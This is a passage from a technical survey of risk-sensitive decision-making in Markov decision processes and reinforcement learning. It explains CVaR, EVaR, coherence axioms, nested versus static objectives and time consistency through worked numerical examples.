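| Chernoff bound | 2.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00328 |
| Risk-neutral | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.24 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00573 |
| Nested threshold | 0.00154 | 0.00837 | 1 |
| True optimum | 6.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.000785 |

At the lowest target, checking the whole front reduces the probability of failure from roughly 1 in 9,000 under the risk-neutral policy to 1 in 79,000. Relying on the bound instead leads to almost twice the probability of failure that checking the front does. The nested objective's policy is about 14 times as likely to fail as the risk-neutral policy at this target, and it is certain to fail at the highest target.

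But the front is still far from the optimum. Its probability of failure is 20 times the lowest achievable at the 25% target and about four times the lowest achievable at the 50% target. The gap at 50% may matter more in practice, because it is the difference between failing once in about 300 runs and once in about 1,300.

The improvements in percentiles were small. The 5th percentile was 37 for the front and 36 for the risk-neutral policy, and the 10th percentile was 40 for both. The average over the worst 5% of outcomes was 32.54 for the front and 31.45 for the risk-neutral policy. The nested policies scored lower than the risk-neutral one on all of these measures. In this shop, a planner concerned with the worst 5% or 10% of outcomes would gain little by using the front instead of maximizing expected return, though she would gain more if she cared about very rare failures.

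All these calculations assume known probabilities, and Marthe and colleagues leave learning them to future work. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) addresses part of this problem by studying how much data a learner needs to find the best exponential-utility policy when the transition probabilities are unknown.

The gap to the true optimum arises mainly because policies on the front ignore the reward collected so far, so more data would not close it. Marthe and colleagues point out that the shop's income varies a lot in every period, so its distance from the target varies too, and the best order depends on that distance. They report that the gap can become insignificant in problems where the agent must reach a goal and receives few rewards on the way.

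The planner who picks one of the four plans twice and needs a total of 145 faces the same limitation. Under exponential utility, she picks the same plan both times, because her first result does not affect her second choice. The front therefore contains only A twice, B twice and D twice. Of these, A twice is the best for her target, but it misses with probability 0.19, compared with 0.05 for the best policy that takes the first result into account.

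## Conditional value at risk and learning the whole distribution of returns

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It lies between a percentile, which does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, and EVaR, which often equals a plan's worst return.

For plan C at α = 5%, the worst outcomes are the 4% chance of losing 400 and a further 1% in which the plan returns its usual 75:

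CVaR(C at 5%) = (0.04 × (−400) + 0.01 × 75) / 0.05 = −305

If the possible loss grew to 4 million, CVaR would fall to about −3.2 million, while the 5th percentile would stay at 75.

Some descriptions define CVaR as the expected return given that the return is at or below the percentile. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but not for plan C. Every outcome of C is at or below the percentile, 75, so this definition gives 56, the plan's ordinary mean.

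| Plan | 5th percentile | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 25% | CVaR at 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −100 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 75 | −305 | −1 | 37 | 56 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 70 |

The planner chooses B at any level below 40% and A at any level above it. It never chooses D, because up to 50% D's CVaR is its lower return of 45, which is always below B's CVaR, and above 50% A's is higher.

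CVaR is also less sensitive than a percentile to the exact choice of α. When α rises from 3% to 5%, C's percentile jumps from −400 to 75, while its CVaR rises from −400 to −305.

### The coherence axioms

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed the four coherence axioms in 1999. These axioms are the properties listed earlier for EVaR: translation invariance (adding a sure amount), positive homogeneity (rescaling), monotonicity (outcomes that are never worse) and superadditivity (combining plans).

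| Criterion | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Monotonicity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minmax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility (certainty equivalent) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Percentile (VaR) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean minus variance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mean minus standard deviation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
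| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these failures matter more than others. Mean minus variance fails monotonicity, so a planner can raise her score by throwing rewards away, which is hard to defend. Exponential utility fails homogeneity because it values a doubled gamble at less than twice the original. This can be reasonable, since losing 800 points could hurt a planner more than twice as much as losing 400. The homogeneity failure also makes exponential utility fail superadditivity, because two copies of a gamble that win and lose together are one gamble at double the stake.

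Coherence also allows many different objectives. Expected return and minmax both satisfy all four axioms, and they are the two extremes of CVaR, which equals expected return at α = 1 and approaches minmax as α approaches 0. Between these extremes, CVaR rewards diversification, whereas VaR can penalise it. For the two independent ventures from earlier, the CVaR at the 5% level is about −103 if the planner splits her money and −160 if she puts it all into one.

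CVaR violates the independence axiom of expected utility. At the 5% level, the planner strictly prefers B to A. If she faces a 5% chance of losing 1,000 instead of receiving her chosen plan, both choices have a CVaR of −1,000 and she is indifferent between them.

CVaR also ignores good outcomes. Plan E has a 10% chance of returning 250, but at any level up to 90% its CVaR is 50, the same as plan B's. Researchers call this fault "blindness to success".

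### Planning with a target and a shortfall

CVaR looks awkward to optimise, because the set of worst outcomes changes with the policy. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids the difficulty:

CVaR(X at α) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] }

Here z is a target return, and max(z − X, 0) is how far the return falls short of it. Raising the target by one point adds 1 to the first term and P(X < z)/α to the amount subtracted. This increases the total as long as the probability of missing the target is below α, so the best target is the α percentile. For plan C at 5%, the best target is 75 and the average shortfall is 0.04 × 475 = 19, which gives 75 − 19/0.05 = −305 again.

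With z fixed, the planner only has to minimise her average shortfall. That is an expected-utility problem, so dynamic programming can solve it once the state includes the reward collected so far. Bäuerle and Ott used this in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011) to reduce CVaR planning to an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Enlarging the state is an older idea, which *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces back at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility.

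It is convenient to track the part of the target still missing, w, which starts at z and falls by r with every reward r. Let Lₜ(s, w) be the smallest average shortfall achievable from state s at step t. At the end, Lₕ(s, w) = max(w, 0), and for every earlier step

Lₜ(s, w) = minₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Lₜ₊₁(s′, w − r(s, a, s′))

One pass covers every target, and for each α the planner then picks the z that maximises z − L₀(s₀, z)/α, where s₀ is the starting state. As with EVaR, the order of the two choices does not matter because both are maximisations.

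A planner picks one of the four plans, sees the result and picks again. If she has to fix both choices in advance, her best CVaR at α = 25% is 100, from choosing B both times. With a target of 145, the recursion gives a better policy, which is to choose D first, then B if D returns 95 or A if it returns 45. Her total is then 145 with probability 0.95 and −55 with probability 0.05, so her average shortfall from the target is 10 and her CVaR is 145 − 10/0.25 = 105. At α = 20%, this policy has a CVaR of only 95, and she does better choosing B twice.

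As with percentiles, the drawback is the size of the state, so researchers looked for a method that does not need the total.

### A recursion over risk levels that can fail

CVaR has a second formula, in which an imaginary opponent changes the probabilities. The opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest expected return the opponent can achieve. At α = 5%, the largest factor is 20. For plan C, the opponent raises the probability of losing 400 from 0.04 to 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for the return of 75, so the expected return is again −305.

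For a fixed policy, Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler showed how to split this calculation by step. Suppose the opponent multiplies the probability of the next state s′ by ξ(s′). The planner should then evaluate the rest of the run from s′ at the new risk level αξ(s′). Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this into a method for choosing actions:

V(s, α) = maxₐ min_ξ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′, αξ(s′)) ]

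The extra part of the state is now a risk level, which lies between 0 and 1, so a modest grid with interpolation can cover it. Chow and colleagues claimed that the recursion gives the best policy for every risk level at once, and they applied it to path planning on a grid with thousands of states. Several later algorithms built on the result, including one that plans the motion of automated vehicles.

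Hau and colleagues disproved the claim with a single-decision counterexample, in the paper that also corrected the recursion for percentiles. The risk level is 50%, and the run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the planner chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, she has no choice and receives 10.

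If she takes the sure 0, the worst half of her outcomes are all 0, so her CVaR is 0. If she gambles, she gets −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. Her CVaR is then (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

The mistake is to swap a maximum and a minimum. In the correct order, the planner first chooses a policy, and the opponent then chooses probabilities to hurt that policy. Against the sure 0, the opponent makes the first state certain, for a result of 0. Against the gamble, the opponent gives the first state a probability of 0.4, for a result of −14.

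In the recursion, the opponent must commit to the probabilities of the two states before the planner acts. Making the first state certain no longer works, because the planner would respond with the gamble, which has an expected return of 40. Giving the first state a probability of 0.4 doesn't work either, because she would take the sure 0 and the total would be 6. The opponent's best choice is 0.6, which gives a total of 4.

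At that compromise, the first state has a risk level of 60%, where the gamble and the sure payment both have a CVaR of 0. The recursion therefore gives the planner no reason to avoid the gamble, although its true CVaR is 14 points lower. A slightly different sure payment would not break the tie, because the opponent's best compromise would move to the new point where the two actions are equal. A finer grid would not help either, because 4 is the exact solution of the recursion. The percentile version avoids the problem because it involves two maximisations, which the planner can swap safely. Hau and colleagues point out that methods based on the reward collected so far are also unaffected.

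Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, studied why the recursion misjudges the policy it produces. Under such a policy, the planner's action depends on the risk level, which the opponent's choice of probabilities determines. In the example, the value of 4 assumes that she takes the sure payment when the opponent gives the first state a low probability and the gamble when it gives that state a high one. A real run has no opponent, so she has to take one action in that state.

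Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion's value is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error is an overestimate. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level, which gives up one of the method's main attractions.

### Storing a distribution for every action

The algorithms above assume known probabilities. Distributional reinforcement learning instead uses experience to estimate the whole distribution of the remaining return, while an ordinary learner estimates only its mean. This seems to make CVaR easy to use, because the learner can compute it directly from the stored distribution.

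*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) describes a common way to learn the whole distribution of returns. For each state and action, the learner stores N numbers that estimate evenly spaced percentiles of the remaining return. With N = 10, these are the 5th, 15th, and so on up to the 95th. After a step with reward r, the learner treats r + γq′ as a sample of the return, for each number q′ stored for the next state and its chosen action.

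The estimate for the percentile at level τ then moves up by a small step times τ if the sample is higher, or down by the same step times 1 − τ if it is lower. For the 5th percentile, one downward move is as large as 19 upward ones. The estimate therefore settles where about 5% of samples lie below it. Algorithms usually smooth these moves when a sample is close to the estimate.

Storing too few percentiles can hide a rare loss. Plan C's loss has a probability of only 4%. With N = 10, the lowest estimate is for the 5th percentile, so all ten estimates would settle at 75 and the plan would look safe. With N = 50, two of the estimates would settle at −400.

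An ordinary distributional learner averages the numbers it stores for each action and takes the action with the highest mean. A risk-averse version averages only the lowest fraction α of them. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), showed that this rule can fail to optimise either of the two objectives it resembles, static CVaR and nested CVaR. Static CVaR applies the measure once to the whole return, while nested CVaR works backwards from the last step, applying the measure at each step to that step's reward plus the value computed for the next step.

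A small change to the traveller's problem shows how this happens. Suppose the new ticket is worth 20 or −10 with equal probability instead of a sure 5, and she uses CVaR at 60%. If she misses her connection, standby has a CVaR of −10 and the ticket has a CVaR of −5, so she chooses the ticket. At the start, the tight connection followed by the ticket has a CVaR of 61.7, which is higher than the loose connection's 60.

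| Method | Choice | Value under that method |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the remaining return | Tight connection, then ticket | 61.7 |
| Static CVaR | Tight connection, then standby | 63.3 |
| Nested CVaR | Loose connection | 60 |

The rule differs from static CVaR because it evaluates the choice at the hub in isolation. All the outcomes after a missed connection fall within the worst 60% for the whole journey, so static CVaR compares them by their average, which is higher for standby. The rule differs from nested CVaR because the learner passes back the ticket's full distribution of returns. Nested CVaR passes back only the value −5, which lowers the tight connection's value to 58.3, below that of the loose one.

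Lim and Malik proposed a new update to correct the problem. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), their work focuses on the special case where an optimal CVaR policy depends only on the ordinary state. In general, the policy must also depend on the reward collected so far.

### Adding the running total

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the two ideas by storing a distribution for each pairing of an ordinary state with a "stock", their name for the running total. For CVaR with a target of z, the planner can start the stock at −z, so that the amount by which it ends below zero is the shortfall from the target. If she learns the distributions for many starting stocks, she can choose the target afterwards.

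Their learning agent, DηN, uses a neural network to estimate these distributions. They tested it on small grids and on the video game Pong, where one trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its starting stock. The Pong result supports using stock in a more complex task, though controlling a score is a different problem from limiting rare losses.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) addresses two practical weaknesses of Bäuerle and Ott's method. First, the shortfall appears only at the end of a run, so the learner gets no feedback before then. Second, in an endless discounted problem, the update multiplies the old estimates by γ without adding any reward. Repeated updates therefore shrink any bounded starting estimates to zero, which gives no information about the best policy.

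Their solution is to pay the learner at each step for reducing the shortfall. With w as the part of the target still missing, a reward r pays

max(w, 0) − max(w − r, 0)

If the learner is 100 points short of its target, a reward of 30 counts as 30. Once it has reached the target, further gains count as zero, and a loss counts only by the amount it takes the total below the target. Bowling and colleagues use the same method when they reward a planner for each change in utility. With discounting, the learner also divides the missing amount by γ after every step. Muni and colleagues prove that their update converges to the right values from any bounded starting estimates.

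They tested it on a grid where a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding craters. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 10 for each crater, and it sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They used 5,000 values for the missing amount, repeated the training with 10 random seeds, and ran each resulting policy 10,000 times at risk levels from 1% to 100%. One algorithm used the known transition probabilities, and the other used Q-learning.

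At low risk levels, both algorithms achieved a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy and entered fewer craters. The two algorithms had similar results except at levels between about 50% and 60%, where the best route changes from a corridor along the bottom to a longer and safer path. Q-learning had converged after 50,000 training iterations. These results are good evidence that the method works on a problem small enough for a table of values, but Muni and colleagues have not yet tested it with neural networks.

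Their guarantee also weakens as α gets smaller. If neighbouring grid values are Δ apart, the policy's CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α) below the best possible. Suppose rewards lie between −10 and 10 points and γ = 0.9, so that 5,000 grid values are about 0.04 apart. The CVaR can then fall short of the best possible by up to 0.36 points at α = 100%, about 7 points at 5% and 36 points at 1%. A planner who cares about very rare disasters therefore needs a much finer grid for the same guarantee.

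### Weighting every percentile

CVaR gives equal weight to every percentile below α and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure lets the planner choose the weights herself:

M(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) q(u) du

Here q(u) is the return at percentile u. The weights φ(u) integrate to 1 and never increase with u, so a better outcome never counts more than a worse one. CVaR is the case where φ(u) is 1/α for u up to α and zero above it.

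One simple choice is half the mean plus half the CVaR at 5%. It values A at −10, B at 50, C at −124.5 and D at 57.5, so D ranks first among these four, which never happens with CVaR alone. Plan E scores 60, ahead of B's 50, because its possible gain now counts. Another choice is φ(u) = 2(1 − u), which gives the expected return of the worse of two independent runs. This equals the mean minus the Gini deviation with a weight of 1.

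Moghimi and Ku optimise these measures by extending Rockafellar and Uryasev's approach, replacing the single target with a concave utility function h. The best h depends on the distribution of returns, so the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current h and recalculating h from the policy's returns. They prove convergence for finite problems and report better results than existing risk-sensitive methods, both when the learner interacts with its environment and when it has only a fixed set of past data. Learning from past data suits a planner who cannot practise, provided the data contain the rare outcomes she worries about.

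Optimizing the policy and the target in turn can get stuck on a worse plan. Suppose the planner uses CVaR at 5% and starts with plan A, whose best target is −100. Neither A nor B ever returns less than −100, so at that target she has no reason to switch to B, even though B's CVaR is 150 points higher. Trying a range of targets, as Bäuerle and Ott's formulation allows, avoids this.

### Other ways of discounting

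Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, extend the running-total method to a broad class of objectives and to other kinds of discounting. Their objectives have the form

max over z of { z + E[f(X − z)] }

Different choices of f give several of the criteria already described. Setting f(x) = −max(−x, 0)/α gives CVaR, f(x) = (1 − exp(−βx))/β gives the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, and f(x) = x − λx² gives mean minus variance. A planner can therefore handle all three in the same way, by solving an expected-utility problem for each z and then choosing the best z.

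Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after t steps has the weight 1/(1 + kt), so each extra step of delay reduces its value by a smaller fraction than the last. With k = 1, the first step halves the value, while the tenth reduces it by only an eleventh. The planner then has to track the time as well as the running total.

Moghimi and colleagues illustrate the interaction with six targets on a grid. Each target gives one of two equally likely rewards, except the fourth, which gives a fixed reward. Each target also takes longer to reach than the one before. They calculate the best target exactly, for three levels of risk aversion and two kinds of discounting.

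| Criterion | Constant factor of 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Second target: 70 or 0 | First target: 40 or 0 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.5 | Third target: 40 or 10 | Fifth target: 70 or 20 |
| Exponential utility, β = 1.5 | Fourth target: 20 for certain | Sixth target: 40 or 30 |

The six choices all differ. Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral planner choose a nearer target and both risk-averse planners choose a more distant one. CVaR at any level up to 50% depends only on the lower payment. It selects the fourth target with the constant discount factor, and with hyperbolic discounting it gives the fourth and sixth targets the same value.

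They also trained agents on 50 Atari video games with hyperbolic discounting. One agent took account of how the discount changes over time, while the other acted at every step as if time had just started. After 40 million frames of training, with three random seeds per game, the first agent did better in 39 games. Its average improvement was about 40%, but the median was 18%, so a few large gains raised the average. The experiment tests the treatment of time rather than the choice of risk measure, so it does not show how well CVaR performs in games of this size.

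## Whether the best plan at the start stays best later

A planner who chooses a plan by CVaR may no longer want to finish it if she applies CVaR again partway through. Suppose a run begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, she gets a return of 100. On tails, she has to choose between a sure 14 and a gamble that returns 20 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. She uses CVaR at 50%, the average return over the worst half of outcomes.

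Before the toss, the worst half of the outcomes is everything that can happen after tails. Her CVaR is therefore the average return on tails, which is 14 for the sure payment and 0.8 × 20 = 16 for the gamble, so she plans to gamble. The coin lands tails, and she applies the same criterion again. The worst half of the gamble now consists of the 0.2 chance of nothing and 0.3 of the 0.8 chance of 20, so its CVaR is 0.3 × 20/0.5 = 12. The sure payment is still worth 14, so she takes it, abandoning her plan even though nothing unexpected happened.

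A policy is time consistent if it is best at the start and remains best at every later stage, whatever has happened so far. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) note that policies chosen using static CVaR are generally not time consistent.

Other criteria also produce reversals. Any violation of the independence axiom, such as those by EVaR and the 5th percentile, can lead to a reversal if the planner sees the result of the mixture before she chooses. Under mean minus variance, the traveller also plans to go on standby but prefers the ticket once she is at the hub.

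### Applying the measure at every step

A nested objective, which applies the risk measure afresh at each step, removes the reversal. If ρ is the measure for a single step, the recursion is

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ ρ( r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) )

where s′ is the random next state. On tails, the sure payment is worth 14 and the gamble 12, so that state is worth 14. Before the toss, the planner faces 100 or 14 with equal probability, and the CVaR at 50% is 14. She plans to take the sure payment, and after tails she still wants it.

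Andrzej Ruszczyński developed the theory of these objectives for MDPs in 2010. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) restate its main conditions in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*. A run with no rewards has a value of zero, raising rewards never lowers the value, and a reward received now counts in full. The measure must also be time consistent, meaning that if two plans pay the same now and one is at least as good from the next step onwards in every case, that plan is at least as good now. Together, these conditions imply that the measure has the nested form. Static CVaR is not time consistent, because both plans pay 100 on heads and the sure payment is better after tails, yet the gamble has the better CVaR before the toss.

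Under a Markov risk measure, if the policy depends only on the current state, so does the value of the remaining rewards. An optimal policy then needs only the state and the step, not the larger state that static CVaR requires. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz add that in infinite-horizon discounted problems, the nested form also gives an optimal policy that stays the same at every step.

The drawback is that a nested value no longer describes the distribution of the whole return. If the planner intends to gamble, her total is 100 with probability 0.5, 20 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.1. Static CVaR at 50% is 16 however she learns the result, but nested CVaR depends on what she learns first:

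- If a single draw decides everything, it is 16.
- If she sees the coin first, it is 12.
- If she first learns whether she will end with nothing, it is about 23.1. Once she has ruled that out, she has 20 with probability 4/9 or 100 with probability 5/9, which has a CVaR of 28.9. Before that, her value is 0.4 × 28.9/0.5.

None of these differences affects what she finally receives. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the related point that nested values can depend on the order in which rewards arrive, and *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes nested measures as "typically hard to interpret".

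Nested objectives did worse in Hau and colleagues' experiments because caution accumulated, and how much accumulates also depends on how many steps the run is divided into. If a total is the sum of independent, identically distributed normal gains, dividing it into four times as many steps doubles the amount that nested CVaR deducts from the mean. This is a practical problem in hedging, where a trader offsets the risk of a financial contract by buying and selling other assets. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) uses a static objective and notes that a nested value depends on how often the trader adjusts her position, except under exponential utility.

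### Learning with Markov risk measures

A learner can estimate an expected value from single observed transitions, but most risk measures are not averages, so one transition gives a biased estimate. Ruszczyński and Zhang avoid this bias with "mini-batch" measures. From the same state and action, the learner draws N possible next states and keeps the lowest value. The expected value of that minimum is a coherent risk measure, and each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. With N = 2, the gamble after tails is worth 0.8² × 20 = 12.8, because the minimum is 20 only if both draws are 20, so the sure 14 is again better. The learner can make the measure less cautious by mixing the minimum with the batch's average.

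They use these measures in a form of Q-learning that describes each state and action by d features, which lets it handle problems too large for a table. They prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall from the best policy over K training runs is at most of the order of

d^(3/2) × h × N^(h−1) × √K

apart from logarithmic factors, where h is the horizon. The shortfall per run therefore tends to zero as training continues. But N^(h−1) grows quickly with the horizon. With N = 2 it is 16 for 5 steps and 524,288 for 20, so the guarantee is useful mainly for short problems. The learner also needs a simulator that can draw several next states from the same state, since a real run supplies only one.

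### Which objectives the recursion can optimise

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined which static objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly in every MDP with a finite horizon and no discounting. The state in these problems does not include the reward collected so far. In each state, their recursion stores the whole distribution of the remaining return for each action and keeps the action whose distribution scores best on the objective.

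Such an objective must have two properties. Let P, Q and R be distributions of the return.

- Independence, much as in expected utility: if P scores at least as high as Q, mixing both with R in the same proportions does not reverse the order.
- Translation: if P scores at least as high as Q, it still does after every return in both rises by the same amount.

The proof that independence is necessary uses an MDP in which chance leads either to R or to a choice between P and Q. If independence fails, the recursion can pick P even when Q would be better for the whole run. The coin toss is an example, with the sure 14 as P, the gamble as Q and the 100 as R. The proof for translation puts a fixed reward before the choice instead.

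The theorem is that the only continuous objectives the recursion can optimise are expected return, exponential utility (including its risk-seeking form), and objectives that rank plans the same way as one of these. An objective is continuous if shifting a little probability to a nearby return changes the score only slightly.

The proof starts from the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Independence and continuity imply that the objective ranks plans by the expected value of some utility function f. Now take an even chance of 0 or h, and let φ(h) be the sure amount that is equally good. By translation, the two remain equally good when the planner already has x:

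½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiate both sides twice with respect to h, then set h = 0, where φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) = ½. The result is

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x)

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore the same at every x, so risk aversion is constant. If the ratio is zero, f is a straight line, and otherwise it is an exponential.

Koenig and Simmons already noted that only linear and exponential utilities let a planner ignore past costs. The new result is that storing whole distributions does not help. This is why a distributional learner that chooses by CVaR in each state can fail, as Lim and Malik found. The theorem does not cover percentiles, because they are not continuous, but they still fail independence. Minmax is not continuous either, but it has both properties, and its recursion works.

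The limit applies to choosing a policy, not to evaluating one. For a fixed policy, a recursion that stores N percentiles can approximate CVaR at level α with an error of at most hΔ/(2Nα), where h is the number of steps and Δ is the range of the return. With 20 steps, a range of 200 points, 1,000 percentiles and α = 25%, the error is at most 8 points.

Research on risk measures led to a similar result. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer studied time-consistent measures whose value at the start depends only on the distribution of the final total. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) gives a version of their theorem, in which any such measure that also responds to every possible loss must be the certainty equivalent under exponential utility or one of its limits, expected return and the worst case. Only those two limits are coherent, so a planner who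 wants a coherent measure between them has to give up either time consistency or a value that depends only on the distribution of the total.

*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that exponential utility is consistent only if the planner keeps the same β. With discounting, β must stay the same for amounts converted to their value at the start. The planner who chose between plans A and D at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, intended to switch from D to A at step 14. If she resets β to 0.02 then, she will stay with D.

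### Carrying the target forward

If the state includes the reward collected so far, the translation property is unnecessary because the planner's choice can depend on that reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that, with this expanded state, a finite horizon and no discounting, their distributional recursion works if and only if the objective satisfies a form of independence, as every expected utility does.

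Under CVaR, the best plan at the start may not stay best later, but CVaR becomes an expected utility once the planner fixes the target z in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Before the coin toss, 20 is one of the best targets for the plan to gamble. After tails, the gamble falls short of 20 by 4 points on average and the sure payment by 6, so a planner who keeps this target gambles as she intended. She switches to the sure payment only if she picks a new target after tails, such as 14, which the sure payment meets in full.

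The other criteria that cause reversals also become consistent once the planner fixes a number at the start: a target return for percentiles, the mean y for mean minus variance, and β for EVaR.

| Criterion | Can a fresh evaluation reverse the plan? | What the planner must carry forward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | No | Nothing |
| Minmax | No, if the plan comes from the recursion | Nothing |
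| Exponential utility | No | β |
| Other expected utilities, including threshold probability | No, if she counts past rewards | Reward so far |
| Percentile (VaR) | Yes | Reward so far and target |
| Mean minus variance | Yes | Reward so far and y |
| CVaR | Yes | Reward so far and target |
| EVaR | Yes | β chosen at the start |
| Nested objectives | No, if the plan comes from the recursion | Nothing |

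The condition on minmax and nested objectives is necessary because a plan can have the best value at the start and still include a poor action in a state that does not affect that value. The recursion avoids this by choosing the best action in every state.

### Whether inconsistency is a fault in a single run

The planner who picks one of the four plans, sees the result and picks again wants the highest 5th percentile for her total. If she applies this criterion again after seeing the first result, she always picks C, because that result adds the same amount to every option and so does not change their ranking.

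| Approach | First plan | Second plan | 5th percentile of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the best initial plan | D | B after 95, A after 45 | 145 |
| Re-plan with foresight | B | C | 125 |
| Re-plan without foresight | D | C | 120 |
| Nested percentile | C | C | −325 |

The argument for committing to the initial plan is that the planner gets only one run and cares about the distribution of its total. If she has promised someone a 95% chance of reaching 145, the promise holds only if she carries out the plan it was based on. *Distributional Deep Hedging* favours commitment by keeping the static objective, as do methods such as Bäuerle and Ott's that optimise the CVaR of the whole return.

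The economist Mark Machina defended commitment in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. After the toss, the child who lost asks for another toss, since the mother prefers tossing to choosing. The mother refuses because the child has already had a fair chance. Her preferences take account of a risk that is now over, and Machina saw nothing irrational in that.

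The opposing view is that a decision should not depend on events that can no longer happen. In *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel raise this objection to static risk criteria in general. The coin toss supports their point, because what the planner should do after tails depends on what she would have received after heads. If heads had paid 10 instead of 100, the initial CVaR would have been 10 with the sure payment and 8 with the gamble, so she would have planned to take the sure payment. Fairness gives the mother a reason to care about the earlier toss, but it is hard to see why missing out on 100 rather than 10 should make a gamble more attractive.

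Defourny and colleagues therefore recommend applying risk requirements separately in each state, even though this gives up an explicit objective for the whole return. They tested this in a two-step problem that ends with −1, 1 or 10, where the planner maximises expected return subject to at least an even chance of a positive result. Imposing the requirement in every intermediate state lowered the expected return from 1.32 to 1.29 when the planner could randomise, and from 1.12 to 0.92 when she could not. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) also uses a time-consistent objective, so that the trading policy remains optimal at later stages.

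A consistent objective is not necessarily a sensible one. The nested percentile picks C twice and gives this plan a value of 150, but the total falls below 150 in 7.8% of runs, and its true 5th percentile is −325. Consistency also depends on which measure the planner uses later. If she judged the choice after tails by expected return, the gamble would still be best. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) likewise notes that the equations for a static measure are not unique, so the later problems for which a policy is optimal can vary with the equations used.

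Shapiro and Li construct later risk measures that make any policy time consistent, provided that at every step no alternative has a lower immediate cost in every outcome. In the coin toss, both the gamble and the sure payment meet this condition, so each is time consistent under some later measure. They acknowledge that their measures depend on the policy. A planner who demands consistency therefore also has to justify her later measure on its own merits.

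Re-planning with foresight is for a planner who keeps her criterion but cannot commit to a plan. The economist Robert Strotz described it in 1955 for consumers who expect to depart from their own plans, and said they should choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci later developed the idea for general control problems, as a game between the planner's present and future selves. In the example, the planner knows that she will pick C second, so she starts with B and gets 125. This is better than starting with D without foreseeing her second choice, but 20 points worse than commitment. Before the coin toss, such a planner would give up as much as 2 points to have the sure 14 removed, because she would then have to gamble, as she now wants to.

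Inconsistency is therefore harmful in a single run mainly when the planner recalculates without allowing for it. Defourny and colleagues warn that this is common in rolling-horizon planning, where a program solves the problem again at every step. A program that stores its policy can easily commit to it, and one that has to recalculate can keep its original target instead of its original percentile. Commitment is harder for an organisation when different people make the later decisions, so foresight is the better choice there.

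A planner's ability to commit to a plan does not justify the criterion she used to choose it. Under mean minus variance, a committed planner may still seek losses after good luck, and she would be right to regret that plan. She may also discover during the run that her probabilities were wrong, which is a good reason to re-plan under any criterion.

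## When the planner's model may be wrong

The comparisons so far assumed the planner's probabilities were exact. A planner who repeats a plan can tolerate some error, because she can correct her model between runs if the plan fails more often than she expected. With only one run, she may discover the error too late. Her model has to come from other evidence, such as records of similar plans or a simulator.

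A small error in an estimated probability can reverse her choice. Suppose she has 50 records of plan C, and two of them show the loss of 400. She estimates its probability at 4%, so C's 5th percentile is 75 and she ranks C first. If the true probability is 6%, the 5th percentile is −400. She can hardly distinguish the two cases from her records, since at 6% she would still see two or fewer losses about 42% of the time.

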